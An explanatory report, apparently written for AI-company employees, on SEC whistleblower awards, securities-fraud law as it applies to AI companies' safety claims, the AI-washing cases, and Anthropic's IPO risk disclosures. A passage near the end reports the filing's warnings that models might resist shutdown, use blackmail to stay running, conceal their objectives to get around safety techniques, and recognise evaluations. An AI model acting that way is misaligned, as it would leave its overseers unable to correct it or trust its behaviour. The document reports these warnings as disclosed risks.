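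Large awards can still be a generous share of the settlement. Silver Law Group (2026), which represents whistleblowers, announced a $19.95 million award to a client after a settlement of more than $75 million, so the award was at most about 27% of the settlement. This is probably the June award of about $20 million that Legal 500's *SEC Whistleblower Awards Are Rebounding* (2026) describes. In that case, the SEC considered the whistleblower's 10-month delay in reporting.

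### How often the SEC pays

The SEC's awards fell sharply after fiscal 2023 and partly recovered in fiscal 2026. The table's figures come from the National Law Review's *Fewer Cases, Sharper Focus* and Wang's *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (2026), except for the approximate numbers of tips, which come from another National Law Review article. The average for 2026 is the total awarded that year divided by the number of recipients.

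| Fiscal year | Whistleblower tips | Total awarded | People | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,000 | about $600 million | 68 | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | 24,000 | $255 million | 47 | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | 27,000 | about $60 million | 48 | $1.25 million |
| 2026 | 26,000 | more than $158 million | 65 | $2.4 million |

The totals show what the SEC awarded, not what it paid out that year. In fiscal 2025 it paid whistleblowers about $170 million, presumably mostly for awards it had made earlier.

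Awards are rare compared with tips, partly because most tips never lead to a case in which anyone could claim one. The SEC granted awards to about one in seven of the people whose claims it decided in fiscal 2025. Someone who had worked closely with investigators would have had much better odds, because the applicants included people whose tips had nothing to do with the case.

The SEC denied all 24 whistleblower claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. Only one other fiscal year since 2016 had started with three months of no awards. In March the SEC awarded three people about $570,000, and in April it awarded one person more than $50 million. In June it made awards of about $800,000, $7 million and $20 million.

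Wang added up the program's awards in August and concluded that it was in decline. The awards totaled $88 million, but nearly 90% of that had gone to three people, and 14 others had received less than $500,000 each. Stephen Kohn, the chairman of the National Whistleblower Center, told her that small awards and "overly technical denials" were self-defeating, because it takes large awards to persuade senior executives to come forward.

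The SEC then awarded about $70 million more in the last seven weeks of the fiscal year. The average for the full year was nearly twice the 2025 average but less than half the 2024 average. A single award made up about a third of the total, so the average is a poor guide to what most people received.

Much of the optimism comes from law firms that represent whistleblowers, usually for a share of the award, so they benefit when more people decide that a tip is worth filing. Legal 500's article on the rebound is close to an advertisement and urges insiders not to wait. In Phillips & Cohen's *SEC Whistleblower Program Annual Report for FY 2025 Shows "Reason for Cautious Optimism"* (2026), Sean McKessy, a partner at the firm and the first head of the SEC's whistleblower office, predicted that awards would rise because staff had recommended them in 82 more cases. He was right about the total. Smoak,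 writing for another such firm, however, still finds the SEC "stingy" with awards, though she thinks the program has the agency's strong support.

Awards a few years from now will depend on the cases the SEC is bringing today, so neither side's figures are of much use for predicting them. In fiscal 2026 the SEC obtained orders for $1.095 billion, but a court treated $235 million of that as already satisfied in a separate case, leaving about $860 million. Even if the SEC collected all of it and paid whistleblowers 30% in every case, the awards would total about $258 million, less than half of what it awarded in fiscal 2023. Related actions could add to this, but many SEC cases do not start with a whistleblower, and some end in sanctions too small for an award.

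The SEC is also bringing few cases against large companies that could pay the biggest sanctions. Less than 7% of its new standalone cases in fiscal 2026 targeted public companies or their subsidiaries, the lowest share since at least 2013, according to Cornerstone Research figures in Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026).

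## Which AI companies the SEC can reach

The SEC can act against almost any AI company that has sold shares to American investors, including companies whose shares do not trade on a stock exchange. Neither private nor public companies may deceive investors, and they differ mainly in how much they have to disclose. OpenAI, which was still private in December 2026, does not have to publish quarterly results, while Anthropic, which listed that November, now has to report to investors regularly.

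### The ban on fraud and the duty to report

The ban on securities fraud applies to every issuer, private or public. The SEC mostly enforces it through section 17(a) of the Securities Act, which covers offering and selling securities, and Rule 10b-5, which covers buying and selling them. Both forbid false statements about material facts, those a reasonable investor would probably take into account. They also forbid half-truths, which mislead because of what they leave out.

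Rule 10b-5 requires the SEC to prove scienter, meaning intent or recklessness, but parts of section 17(a) require only negligence. The SEC often charges both when it thinks someone lied, and only section 17(a) when it thinks someone was negligent.

Companies must report to the SEC if they have registered securities with it, usually because they sold shares to the public or listed on an exchange. They must publish audited annual reports, quarterly reports and prompt reports of certain events, such as a chief executive's departure. A private company can also acquire the same duties if it has too many shareholders. The main threshold is 2,000, but employees who received their shares as pay generally do not count toward it, which helps large start-ups stay private.

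Companies with reporting duties must also maintain disclosure controls, which are procedures for getting information to the people who write the reports. If a safety team found a flaw serious enough to force the company to withdraw its main product, and nobody told the staff drafting the quarterly report, the company might have violated the rule on controls even if no one meant to deceive investors. The same breakdown at a private company would not violate any such rule.

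Even a public company does not have to announce every failed safety test. SEC staff have issued guidance on AI disclosures and an advisory committee has proposed more, but neither was binding (EconoTimes, *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action*, 2026). AI companies therefore follow much the same general disclosure rules as carmakers.

### How a private company comes under the fraud rules

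To sell securities, a company must register them with the SEC or qualify for an exemption. Large start-ups usually rely on exemptions in Regulation D, which let them raise unlimited amounts, mainly from institutions and wealthy people. They then notify the SEC on Form D, a short form that lists the company's executives and directors, the exemption it is using and the amount it hopes to raise. The form does not cover the company's products or their risks.

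The whistleblower law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto says in *Blowing the Whistle as an AI Employee* that the SEC program may cover a private company if it has filed a Form D. Anyone can check for the form on the SEC's website. But the fraud rules apply to any company that offers or sells securities, whether or not it files the form, so failing to find one does not mean the SEC has no authority over the company.

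A Form D also does not mean that the SEC has approved anything. In September 2026 the SEC (2026) sued the operators of two purported AI trading businesses, Cryptoaiml and TSAI Pro, which had used falsified Forms D to persuade investors that the agency regulated them.

Other exemptions let small companies sell shares to ordinary people. GenesisAI, the start-up with the nonexistent customer waitlist, used two of them, Regulation Crowdfunding and Regulation A. It raised more than $5.3 million from more than 4,000 investors, according to the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026).

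Investors in a large private round mostly negotiate what they learn. They might see a presentation, financial forecasts, a product demonstration and some confidential documents, and they can ask for more. In late 2026, for example, OpenAI was trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to a Financial Times report cited in World Journal's *傳OpenAI募資受阻 IPO延至明年上半年*. NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investors its revenue could triple in 2027 to about $105 billion. Nothing suggests that the forecast was dishonest, but if OpenAI had known it was baseless, the SEC could have sued before the company went public.

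SEC staff can read a public company's annual report at any time, but they usually see a private company's investor presentation only if they ask for it or somebody sends it to them. An employee who knows what a private company told its investors can therefore give the SEC information it could not easily find itself.

Private rounds have also become very large. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, and a round in May valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026). Some of the money at risk is workers' retirement savings. Reuters reported that New York City's public pension funds had $7 million in Anthropic through private equity holdings before it listed.

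Private AI companies often pay employees partly in shares, and sometimes arrange for them to sell some of those shares to outside investors. Rule 10b-5 covers these sales too. If the company gave the buyers false information to support the price, the SEC could sue it even though the employees received the money.

An employee who sells shares may be committing fraud herself if she knows that the company has hidden a failed safety test and that the buyer would have paid much less had he known. Employees can also be victims, such as when they pay to exercise stock options after executives have lied to them about the company's prospects.

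### Where the main AI companies stand

Of the best-known American developers, only OpenAI was still private in early December 2026.

| Company | AI business | Status in December 2026 | Must report regularly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Its own models and a large stake in OpenAI | Public since 1986 | Yes |
| Alphabet | Google DeepMind | Public since 2004 | Yes |
| Meta | Its own models | Public since 2012 | Yes |
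| SpaceX | xAI | Public since June 2026 | Yes |
| Anthropic | Claude | Public since November 19, 2026 | Yes |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | Private; expects to list in 2027 | No |

Investors cannot buy shares in Google DeepMind or xAI separately, so an employee of either should look at what the parent company has told its shareholders. This can make a tip harder to write, because a false claim about one DeepMind model might matter little to someone deciding whether to buy shares in Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising. A similar claim by Anthropic about one of its own models would probably matter more, because Anthropic sells little else.

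Outsiders saw the finances of SpaceX's AI unit when the company prepared to list. The unit lost $2.47 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than the operating loss of the whole company, according to Next Wave Wire's *OpenAI Pushes Toward $1 Trillion IPO, Pitting Wall Street Against Musk* (2026). SpaceX must now keep publishing such results, and an employee who knows they are wrong can compare them with its internal records.

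Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, the document a company must file before it first sells shares to the public. SEC staff can ask questions about a confidential draft and request changes before investors see it. The company must publish the document at least 15 days before the roadshow, when executives present the offering to investors. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its November offering, according to NTV.

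The listing gave Anthropic's employees more documents to check, including a prospectus with a long account of AI's risks. It also made more of the company's statements relevant to the SEC. While a company is private, the SEC has to connect a false statement to a particular sale of securities, such as a funding round or an employee share sale. Once the company is listed, investors buy its shares every trading day, so a misleading blog post about a new model's safety tests could count as securities fraud, provided that it was material and investors could reasonably be expected to rely on it.

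Anthropic's statements from before it listed are still subject to SEC enforcement. If an executive had lied to investors in the May funding round, an employee could still report it to the SEC, which would generally have until May 2031 to seek a fine. Once a company lists, Sarbanes-Oxley also protects its employees when they report internally.

OpenAI announced its own confidential draft S-1 on June 8. In *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), it said it had not decided when to list, because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it an "ill-advised moment to go public", as Garfinkle (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*. By December the company was aiming for the first half of 2027, according to World Journal, but NTV reported that it had not set a date.

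OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told employees that month that the company would become public and that its business results would face more scrutiny. Until then, its draft stays confidential and it has no regular reports to file. An employee with a concern has to look at what OpenAI tells investors in its private funding rounds.

The SEC would struggle to reach a few kinds of AI developer. A laboratory funded by donations has no investors to deceive. The same is true of a company funded only by its founder, unless it gives its employees shares. The agency can sue a foreign company that defrauds Americans, but it would probably have no case against a Chinese developer that had never sold securities to Americans or done anything else in American markets.

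### The AI-washing cases

The SEC's cases about AI have so far mostly concerned AI washing, which means making false or exaggerated claims to investors about the use or abilities of AI. The defendants have included investment advisers, a listed company, private start-ups and people running scams.

| Date | Defendant | Type of business | What the SEC objected to | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Delphia and Global Predictions | Investment advisers | Claims to use AI for investing that they did not use as described | Settled for $225,000 and $175,000 |
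| January 2025 | Presto Automation | Listed until September 2024 | Hiding that another company owned and ran the AI in its product | Settled without a payment |
| April 2025 | Albert Saniger, founder of Nate | Private start-up | Claim that AI completed purchases without human help | Still in court in mid-2026 |
| August 2026 | GenesisAI and its former chief executive | Private start-up | Baseless forecasts and a nonexistent customer waitlist | Settled for about $109,000 |
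| September 2026 | Cryptoaiml | Purported trading platform | Claim that its AI trading signals were 98% accurate | Newly filed |
| September 2026 | TSAI Pro | Purported trading program | Claim to rent out AI trading bots, which did not exist | Newly filed |

Delphia claimed that its AI could "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big", according to *The First Real Test*, a survey of these cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Global Predictions called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. The SEC charged both companies under the Investment Advisers Act, a separate law for firms that manage or advise on other people's money. An AI developer that does not give investment advice would not fall under that law, so these cases are weak precedents for a company such as OpenAI.

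Presto sold a speech-recognition system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. For a time, another company owned and operated the AI in every unit Presto had installed, and Presto did not tell investors, according to *SEC Enforcement Announces First “AI Washing” Case Against a Public Company* (2025). The SEC charged Presto under section 17(a) and also for failures in its public reports and disclosure controls, according to Ropes & Gray's *AI Washing Enforcement in the Final Days of the Gensler Administration* (2025). The SEC could not have brought those additional charges against a private company without reporting duties.

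Nate was private, and its case shows how much outsiders can miss in a funding round. The company made a shopping app that was supposed to use AI to buy things from any online store. The SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025) alleges that Saniger raised more than $42 million in two early rounds by telling investors that the app worked without human involvement, when he knew that contract workers were typing in many of the orders by hand.

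According to Quinn Emanuel's account of the allegations, Saniger told investors that the app succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, while prosecutors say its real automation rate was "effectively zero" and contractors in a Philippine call center placed the orders. He allegedly restricted access to an internal dashboard that showed the automation rate, and had staff handle investors' orders first so that the app would seem to work smoothly. An engineer with access to the dashboard would therefore have seen a deception that an investor testing the app would have missed.

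Prosecutors also charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud. He pleaded not guilty, and by mid-2026 neither his criminal case nor the SEC's had reached trial. Quinn Emanuel describes the matter as the first about AI disclosures to head toward trial rather than settlement. Companies that settle usually neither admit nor deny the SEC's findings, so the courts have had little chance to decide how broadly these legal theories apply.

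The SEC sued GenesisAI's founder, alleging only that he and the company were negligent because they should have known that their forecasts, which reached $250 million in annual revenue, had no reasonable basis. An employee who can show that executives ignored obvious problems may therefore have something to report, even without an email proving that the executives knew the truth.

In the two September cases, AI served mostly to make invented profits sound plausible, and the schemes had little to do with developing AI. Cryptoaiml's operators impersonated real investment professionals in WhatsApp groups they ran and took more than $12.5 million from over 300 people, according to Ballard Spahr's *SEC Charges WhatsApp-Driven Crypto Fraud Schemes Totaling Over $15 Million* (2026). TSAI Pro's operators took about $2.8 million from roughly 1,715 people.

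Legal 500 found that the SEC brought no cases focused on AI claims in the first half of 2026, though this depends on what counts as a focus. On May 28 the SEC (2026) sued Nathan Fuller, a Texan who allegedly raised about $12.3 million from some 150 investors, partly by promising to use AI trading bots. The SEC described the scheme as a crypto fraud. It brought no case in those six months over a company's claims about an AI product the company had developed.

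### Did whistleblowers play a part?

The SEC did not mention a tip when it announced the Nate, GenesisAI, Cryptoaiml and TSAI Pro cases, and there is no public sign of one in the Delphia, Global Predictions and Presto cases. It thanked the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees brokers, for help with GenesisAI. In June 2022, almost three years before the SEC sued Saniger, a news article questioned Nate's use of AI. None of this rules out a whistleblower, because the SEC would rarely reveal that a tip started a case.

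Whistleblowers would have earned little from these cases. The Delphia, Global Predictions and GenesisAI settlements were too small for an award, and Presto paid nothing (Perera, 2025, *SEC Says Restaurant Tech Co. Misled Investors On AI Product*). The cases against Saniger, Cryptoaiml and TSAI Pro could end in larger sanctions, but the SEC may have trouble collecting them. Saniger's company, Nate, has collapsed, and the people behind the two trading schemes are unidentified and probably overseas.

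By contrast, a leading AI company such as OpenAI or Anthropic could pay a $50 million fine with a small fraction of the money it raised in 2026, and a whistleblower's share would be at least $5 million.

### No safety case yet

None of these cases concerns what a frontier AI company said about the safety of its models. The defendants invented or exaggerated technology, customers or profits. The SEC could use fairly simple facts, such as who typed in an order or whether a waitlist existed, to show that they had misled investors.

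The closest precedents come from medicine. In 2018 the SEC charged Theranos, a private company that had raised more than $700 million by claiming that its analyzer could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood. The analyzer could run only a few tests, and the company used modified commercial machines for most samples. In 2023 the SEC sued the former chief executive of Stimwave, a start-up that made implants to treat pain. One implanted part was allegedly a useless piece of plastic, and the executive had falsely told investors that regulators had approved the device. The law firm Quinn Emanuel treats both cases as forerunners of the AI cases.

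Products like these could harm patients, but the SEC sued because investors had been deceived about whether the technology worked. By the same reasoning, it could sue an AI company that told investors about a safeguard it had never built. The SEC would find it much harder to bring this kind of case over whether a real safeguard was good enough, because experts could honestly disagree.

Gesmer Updegrove expects the next wave of SEC cases against AI companies to concern their finances, such as how they pay for their data centers and how much of their revenue comes from their own investors. The National Law Review's *SEC Again Puts Disclosures in Focus* (2026) similarly argues that the question is now more whether companies' enormous spending can be expected to produce profits than whether they exaggerate their use of AI. Woodcock, the SEC's enforcement director, told Reuters to expect more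 activity in private markets, where his staff are looking at valuations and conflicts of interest.

The SEC could also take an interest in a safety problem. For example, if executives forecast $10 billion in sales from a model that their safety team had said they could not release, investigators could treat it as an ordinary case about a misleading forecast.

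## When a statement about AI safety breaks securities law

To win a fraud case over what an AI company said about safety, the SEC generally has to prove that the company made a false statement or told a misleading half-truth about something material, and that the statement was connected to an offer, purchase or sale of securities. It also has to prove that the company knew the truth, was reckless about it or, under some provisions, was careless.

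The SEC does not have to prove that any investor relied on the statement or lost money, although shareholders who sue for fraud usually must prove both. It can also sue when no accident has happened. In 2023 it sued the software company SolarWinds, which hackers had attacked, over claims about its cybersecurity. The SEC argued that those claims would have broken the law even if the attack had never happened, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024). An AI engineer therefore does not have to wait for a model to hurt someone before reporting that her company lied about the model.

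### Lies, half-truths and silence

The simplest case is a false statement of fact, such as telling investors that outside experts tested a model when they did not. Omissions are harder to judge. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), investors sued a company that stored fuel oil because it had not told them that a new international limit on sulfur could hurt its business. The Supreme Court held unanimously that, under the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements, an omission is a violation only if it makes something the company did say misleading. Justice Sotomayor compared this to the difference between a child not telling his parents he ate a whole cake and telling them he had dessert.

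A private AI developer that tells its investors nothing about safety testing can usually stay silent about a failed test. But if it tells them that a model passed nine tests and omits that it failed a tenth, it has told a half-truth. Companies that are listed or about to list can withhold less, because SEC rules require them to disclose certain things, including the main factors that make their shares risky.

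Much of what AI companies say about safety is opinion. The leading case on opinions is *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), about a pharmacy company that told investors it believed its contracts were legal. The Supreme Court held that an opinion is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong. It can break the law if the speaker does not hold it, if it contains a false fact, or if it omits facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without consulting a lawyer. *Omnicare* concerned registration statements, but lower courts have also applied its approach to Rule 10b-5.

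By the same reasoning, "we believe our model is safe" could be misleading if nobody had tested the model, or if the head of safety had told the chief executive that it was dangerous. One engineer's disagreement would probably not be enough to make the statement misleading. The Court said that a company need not mention a junior lawyer's doubts about a practice that six senior colleagues had approved.

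A safety framework is mostly promises about what a company will do, and breaking a promise is not fraud in itself. The SEC would have to show that the company never meant to keep the promise, or that it kept telling investors it was following the framework after it had stopped. An engineer who discovers a breach should therefore check what the company told investors afterwards.

### What a reasonable investor would want to know

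In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important, meaning that it would have significantly altered the "total mix" of available information. The Court applied this test to Rule 10b-5 in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), in which a company had denied being in merger talks while they were under way. For uncertain events, the Court told judges to weigh probability against magnitude. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Social Science Research Council, points out that people who study AI risk reason in much the same way.

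Suppose an AI company is worth $10 billion, and one model accounts for half of that value. A failed safety test creates a 10% chance that the company will have to withdraw the model. The expected loss is 10% of $5 billion, or $500 million, and most investors would want to know about the failed test. If the chance were one in 10,000, the expected loss would be $500,000, and most would not care. Judges do not apply the test for materiality as a formula, but the example shows why a small chance of a huge loss can matter to investors as much as a likely but modest one.

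The test works strangely for human extinction. The magnitude is as large as possible, but the information does little to help anyone decide whether to buy a share, since an investor who didn't buy would die too. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi, observes that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. A tip about a catastrophic danger will usually be stronger if it also covers less severe but more likely consequences, such as lawsuits or the loss of a major customer.

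Courts ignore vague praise, which lawyers call puffery, because no reasonable investor would rely on it. The judge in the SolarWinds case threw out claims based on the company's blogs and podcasts for this reason, according to Morrison Foerster's *The SEC’s Risk Disclosure and Controls Claims Against SolarWinds Fall*.

It can be hard to predict what a judge will consider vague. *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (Pao, Waxman and Piroli, 2026) describes a lawsuit by General Motors investors over Cruise, the company's self-driving car unit. The judge dismissed claims about phrases such as "fully driverless" but let the investors sue over the statement that the cars had "Level 4 autonomy". Both phrases meant roughly that the car could drive without a human, but an engineering society had published criteria for Level 4, and the judge could not tell at that early stage whether the cars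 met them. Similarly, "our models are safe" would probably count as puffery, while a claim that a model fell below a defined risk threshold in the company's safety framework might not.

Pao and his co-authors work at Cooley, a law firm that advises companies, and they expect some clients to respond by describing their AI in vaguer terms. If they do, investors and whistleblowers will have fewer specific claims to check.

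A judge dismissed a lawsuit against GitLab, which sells software development tools, partly because the company had introduced many of its claims with phrases such as "we believe". Three former employees had said that GitLab's AI did not perform as advertised, but none identified a feature that fell short or explained how. A whistleblower could make the same mistake by leaving those details out of a tip to the SEC.

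### The link to investors and the state of mind

An investor presentation or prospectus is plainly connected to a sale of securities. The connection is less obvious for a safety framework or a page for customers. SolarWinds argued that the SEC could not sue over a statement on the company's website because of the statement's intended audience, but the judge rejected this argument, according to Mondaq's *Latest Developments In The SolarWinds Case*. Investors read company websites too, though the link is weaker if a private company publishes a claim when it is not raising money and never repeats it to investors.

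The state of mind the SEC must prove depends partly on whether someone was selling securities. The provisions of section 17(a) that require only negligence cover offers and sales, so they would be easier to use against a company that is raising money than against a listed company that published a careless blog post.

In a large company, the people who know about a problem are often not the ones who talk to investors. A chief executive may tell investors that a model passed a test, unaware that the safety team knows it failed. Courts disagree about when they can combine what different employees knew to treat the company as dishonest.

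General warnings can also help a company's defense. In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit over what Tesla and Elon Musk said about self-driving cars. According to Pao and colleagues, Tesla had warned investors that the technology was highly complex and constantly changing. The court held that these warnings made fraud a less plausible explanation for the company's missed deadlines. A frontier AI company that repeatedly warns investors that its models are unpredictable could make a similar argument.

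### Warnings that come too late

A warning can be misleading if it describes something as a possibility after it has happened. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle an SEC case about Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. The SEC alleged that Facebook learned of the misuse in 2015 but for more than two years told investors only that someone might misuse its users' data. The charges required proof only of negligence, and Facebook neither admitted nor denied them.

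Two years later, the Ninth Circuit allowed investors to sue Alphabet on a similar theory. Google had discovered a flaw in its social network, Google+, that had exposed users' private data for about three years. Alphabet told investors in its next two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. It later settled for $350 million. The ruling matters to AI employees because most frontier AI companies are headquartered in California, which the Ninth Circuit covers.

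Other judges are more forgiving. The SEC also argued that SolarWinds described cyberattacks as a general possibility when it knew of specific weaknesses and incidents. The New York judge dismissed that claim because he thought the company had already warned investors starkly enough.

In 1995 Congress created a safe harbor that can protect a company's forecasts, such as "we expect to finish testing by June," if meaningful warnings accompany them. It applies only to private lawsuits, so it does not block an SEC case. It also excludes initial public offerings and companies that do not yet report to the SEC, so it covers neither Anthropic's prospectus nor anything that OpenAI told investors while private. Judges have developed a similar doctrine that can still help in these situations. Neither the safe harbor nor the doctrine protects a false statement about the present or the past, such as "we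 have finished testing" when testing is still under way.

### One skipped test, four statements

Suppose a private AI company releases a model in January without running its usual biological-weapons test, to avoid delaying the launch. The chief executive approves the decision, and in March she raises money from investors. A bank that provides a fifth of the company's revenue can cancel its contract if the company skips a safety test. The table shows how the SEC's case would depend on what she tells investors in her presentation.

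| Statement to investors | False or misleading? | Material? | Connected to a sale? | State of mind | SEC's case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We test every model for dangerous abilities before release." | Yes | Yes, because the bank could leave | Yes | She knew it was false | Strong |
| "We may release models before completing our safety tests." | Probably, since it had already done so | Probably, for the same reason | Yes | She knew about the test but may say she thought the warning was enough | Arguable |
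| "We released our January model without its biological-weapons test, and a major customer could leave as a result." | No | Yes, but investors know | Yes | No deception to know about | None |
| "We take safety seriously." | Too vague to prove false | No | Yes | Makes no difference if the statement is only puffery | Very weak |

The SEC would have a harder case against the claim that the company tests every model if a manager had skipped the test without telling the chief executive. It might not be able to prove that she acted intentionally or recklessly, but it could still argue that she was negligent because she should have checked before asking people for money. If there were no contract with the bank, the company could argue that one missed test was a technical detail. The claim would have been true if she had made it in December, before the company skipped the test.

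The SEC would rely on the Facebook case to challenge the warning that the company "may" skip tests, because an investor who reads "may" will probably assume that the company has not skipped any yet. The company would reply that it disclosed this exact risk, and a judge who agreed with the SolarWinds ruling might accept that. The SEC would have a stronger case if the same presentation praised the company's record of careful testing.

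The company that discloses the skipped test has not broken securities law, even if its model later helps someone kill thousands of people. An engineer who reported the skipped test would need a different law to protect her. She might still have a securities violation to report if the disclosure was incomplete. For example, if the company ran half of the test and stopped after seeing alarming results, it would be a half-truth to tell investors only that it had released the model "without" the test.

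A company that tells investors "We take safety seriously" runs very little risk of breaking securities law. The risk rises if the company then describes its testing program in detail without mentioning an exception to it.

### Facebook, Twitter and SolarWinds

Before frontier AI companies raised these questions, two whistleblowers took similar complaints about social media companies to the SEC.

Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal documents before she left in 2021. Her lawyers sent the SEC at least eight complaints that compared the company's public statements with its own research, on subjects including Instagram's effects on teenagers and human trafficking. Facebook had said publicly that, of the hate speech it removed, its systems found more than 90% before any user reported it. Staff estimated in an internal document that the company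 acted on as little as 3 to 5% of the hate speech on Facebook. Both figures could be accurate, but the public one might still be a half-truth. Facebook said that Haugen had misrepresented its work.

Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker, ran security at Twitter until the company fired him in January 2022. That July he sent a complaint to the SEC, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. He alleged that Twitter had misled investors, regulators and its own directors about serious security failures, such as giving thousands of employees access to sensitive systems and running about half of its servers on outdated software. Twitter said that the complaint was full of inaccuracies and that it had fired Zatko for poor performance. Elon Musk cited the allegations when he was trying to get out of buying the company for $44 billion, but he completed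 the purchase in October.

The SEC has announced no case based on either whistleblower's complaints. It does not explain such decisions, so outsiders can't tell whether it found the evidence weak, the statements immaterial or the work not worth the staff time. Both whistleblowers became famous, testified before Congress and had internal evidence and experienced lawyers. A less prominent AI engineer with a similar complaint has little reason to expect the SEC to act quickly, if it acts at all.

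The closest precedent for a case about AI safety is the SEC's October 2023 lawsuit against SolarWinds and its head of information security, Timothy Brown. Hackers whom the US government linked to Russia had hidden malicious code in an update to the company's software, which as many as 18,000 customers installed. A "Security Statement" on the company's website described strong controls on passwords and on who could access its systems. The SEC alleged that, in internal presentations, Brown and others had documented serious problems with both.

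In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case, including a novel argument that the law required SolarWinds to have adequate controls against hackers. But he let the SEC pursue its fraud claim over the Security Statement. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, he found that the statement's assertions about access and passwords misled investors "by a wide margin" if the SEC's allegations were true. He considered the assertions about access material because cybersecurity was so important to the company's business, according to another law firm, Fenwick.

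A frontier AI company's published safety framework resembles the Security Statement. It describes technical precautions that outsiders cannot check, and employees may have documents that contradict it. Safety is also central to the business of a company such as Anthropic, which uses it to attract corporate customers. But it is easier to check whether staff enforced a password policy than whether a model is safe, because experts can look at the same test results and disagree about whether the model is dangerous. The easiest AI cases would concern whether a company ran a test it said it had run.

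The SEC never had to prove its allegations against SolarWinds. The two sides told the judge in July 2025 that they had agreed in principle to settle, and in September the SEC got a new enforcement director, according to the law firm Freshfields. On November 20 the SEC dropped the case for good. In its notice of the dismissal, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the SEC attributed the decision to "the exercise of its discretion" and said the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case.

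Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds* lists reasons the SEC might have lost at trial. Brown did not write the Security Statement. SolarWinds published it for customers almost a year before going public, when it had no public investors to deceive. The 2024 ruling still supports the argument that a technical claim on a website can be securities fraud, but other judges do not have to follow it. The SEC's retreat suggests that it may be reluctant to bring such cases now.

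### What Anthropic told investors

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published its registration statement, which describes the dangers of its own products to investors. The document devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SpaceX used about 38 of 277 pages. Wang and Soni (2026), who saw a draft of Anthropic's filing in September, reported in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that few companies, if any, had ever warned investors that their technology might cause human extinction.

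Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused it or let it act with a high degree of autonomy. It warned that its models might resist shutdown or use blackmail to stay in operation, that criminals could use them for cyberattacks and weapons, and that new models might arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them. It also said the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from an AI catastrophe.

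Some of the disclosures describe what is already happening rather than what might happen. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. The company said its ability to measure whether the models shared its aims might decline as a result. The models were also writing a growing share of its code and doing more of its research, including safety research. In the September draft, Anthropic said its models might be aware of its evaluations, and that this possibility significantly limited its ability to judge how safe they are.

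A company has a strong legal reason to list its risks thoroughly. People who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a material falsehood in the registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive anyone. Adding a page of warnings is a small burden compared with such a lawsuit. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies public offerings, told CBS News that companies commonly list a wide range of risks.

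Mowshowitz read the filing closely and concluded that Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company. He complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. He also notes that the company does not commit to slowing down unless the rest of the industry does. Wang and Soni point out that the draft did not disclose how much Anthropic spends on safety research, although the company had said elsewhere that about 6% of its research computing power went to safety in a sample week in July.

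Chakravorti (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that Anthropic counts harm to other people only when it might cost shareholders money. He wants it to publish a separate "Public Risk Statement" about everyone else. *Warren Warns AI Giant Could Leave 'Americans Holding the Bag'* (Common Dreams) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren worried that retirement savers would soon own the shares through index funds, and wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the risks needed more scrutiny first.

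The usual reply is that Anthropic did what the law requires. Brian Mulberry, a strategist at Zacks Investment Management, said in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* that companies must set out their risks clearly so that people can decide whether to invest. This is a good answer to the complaint that the company frightened investors and then took their money, but it doesn't address Chakravorti's objection to the law itself, which was written for shareholders.

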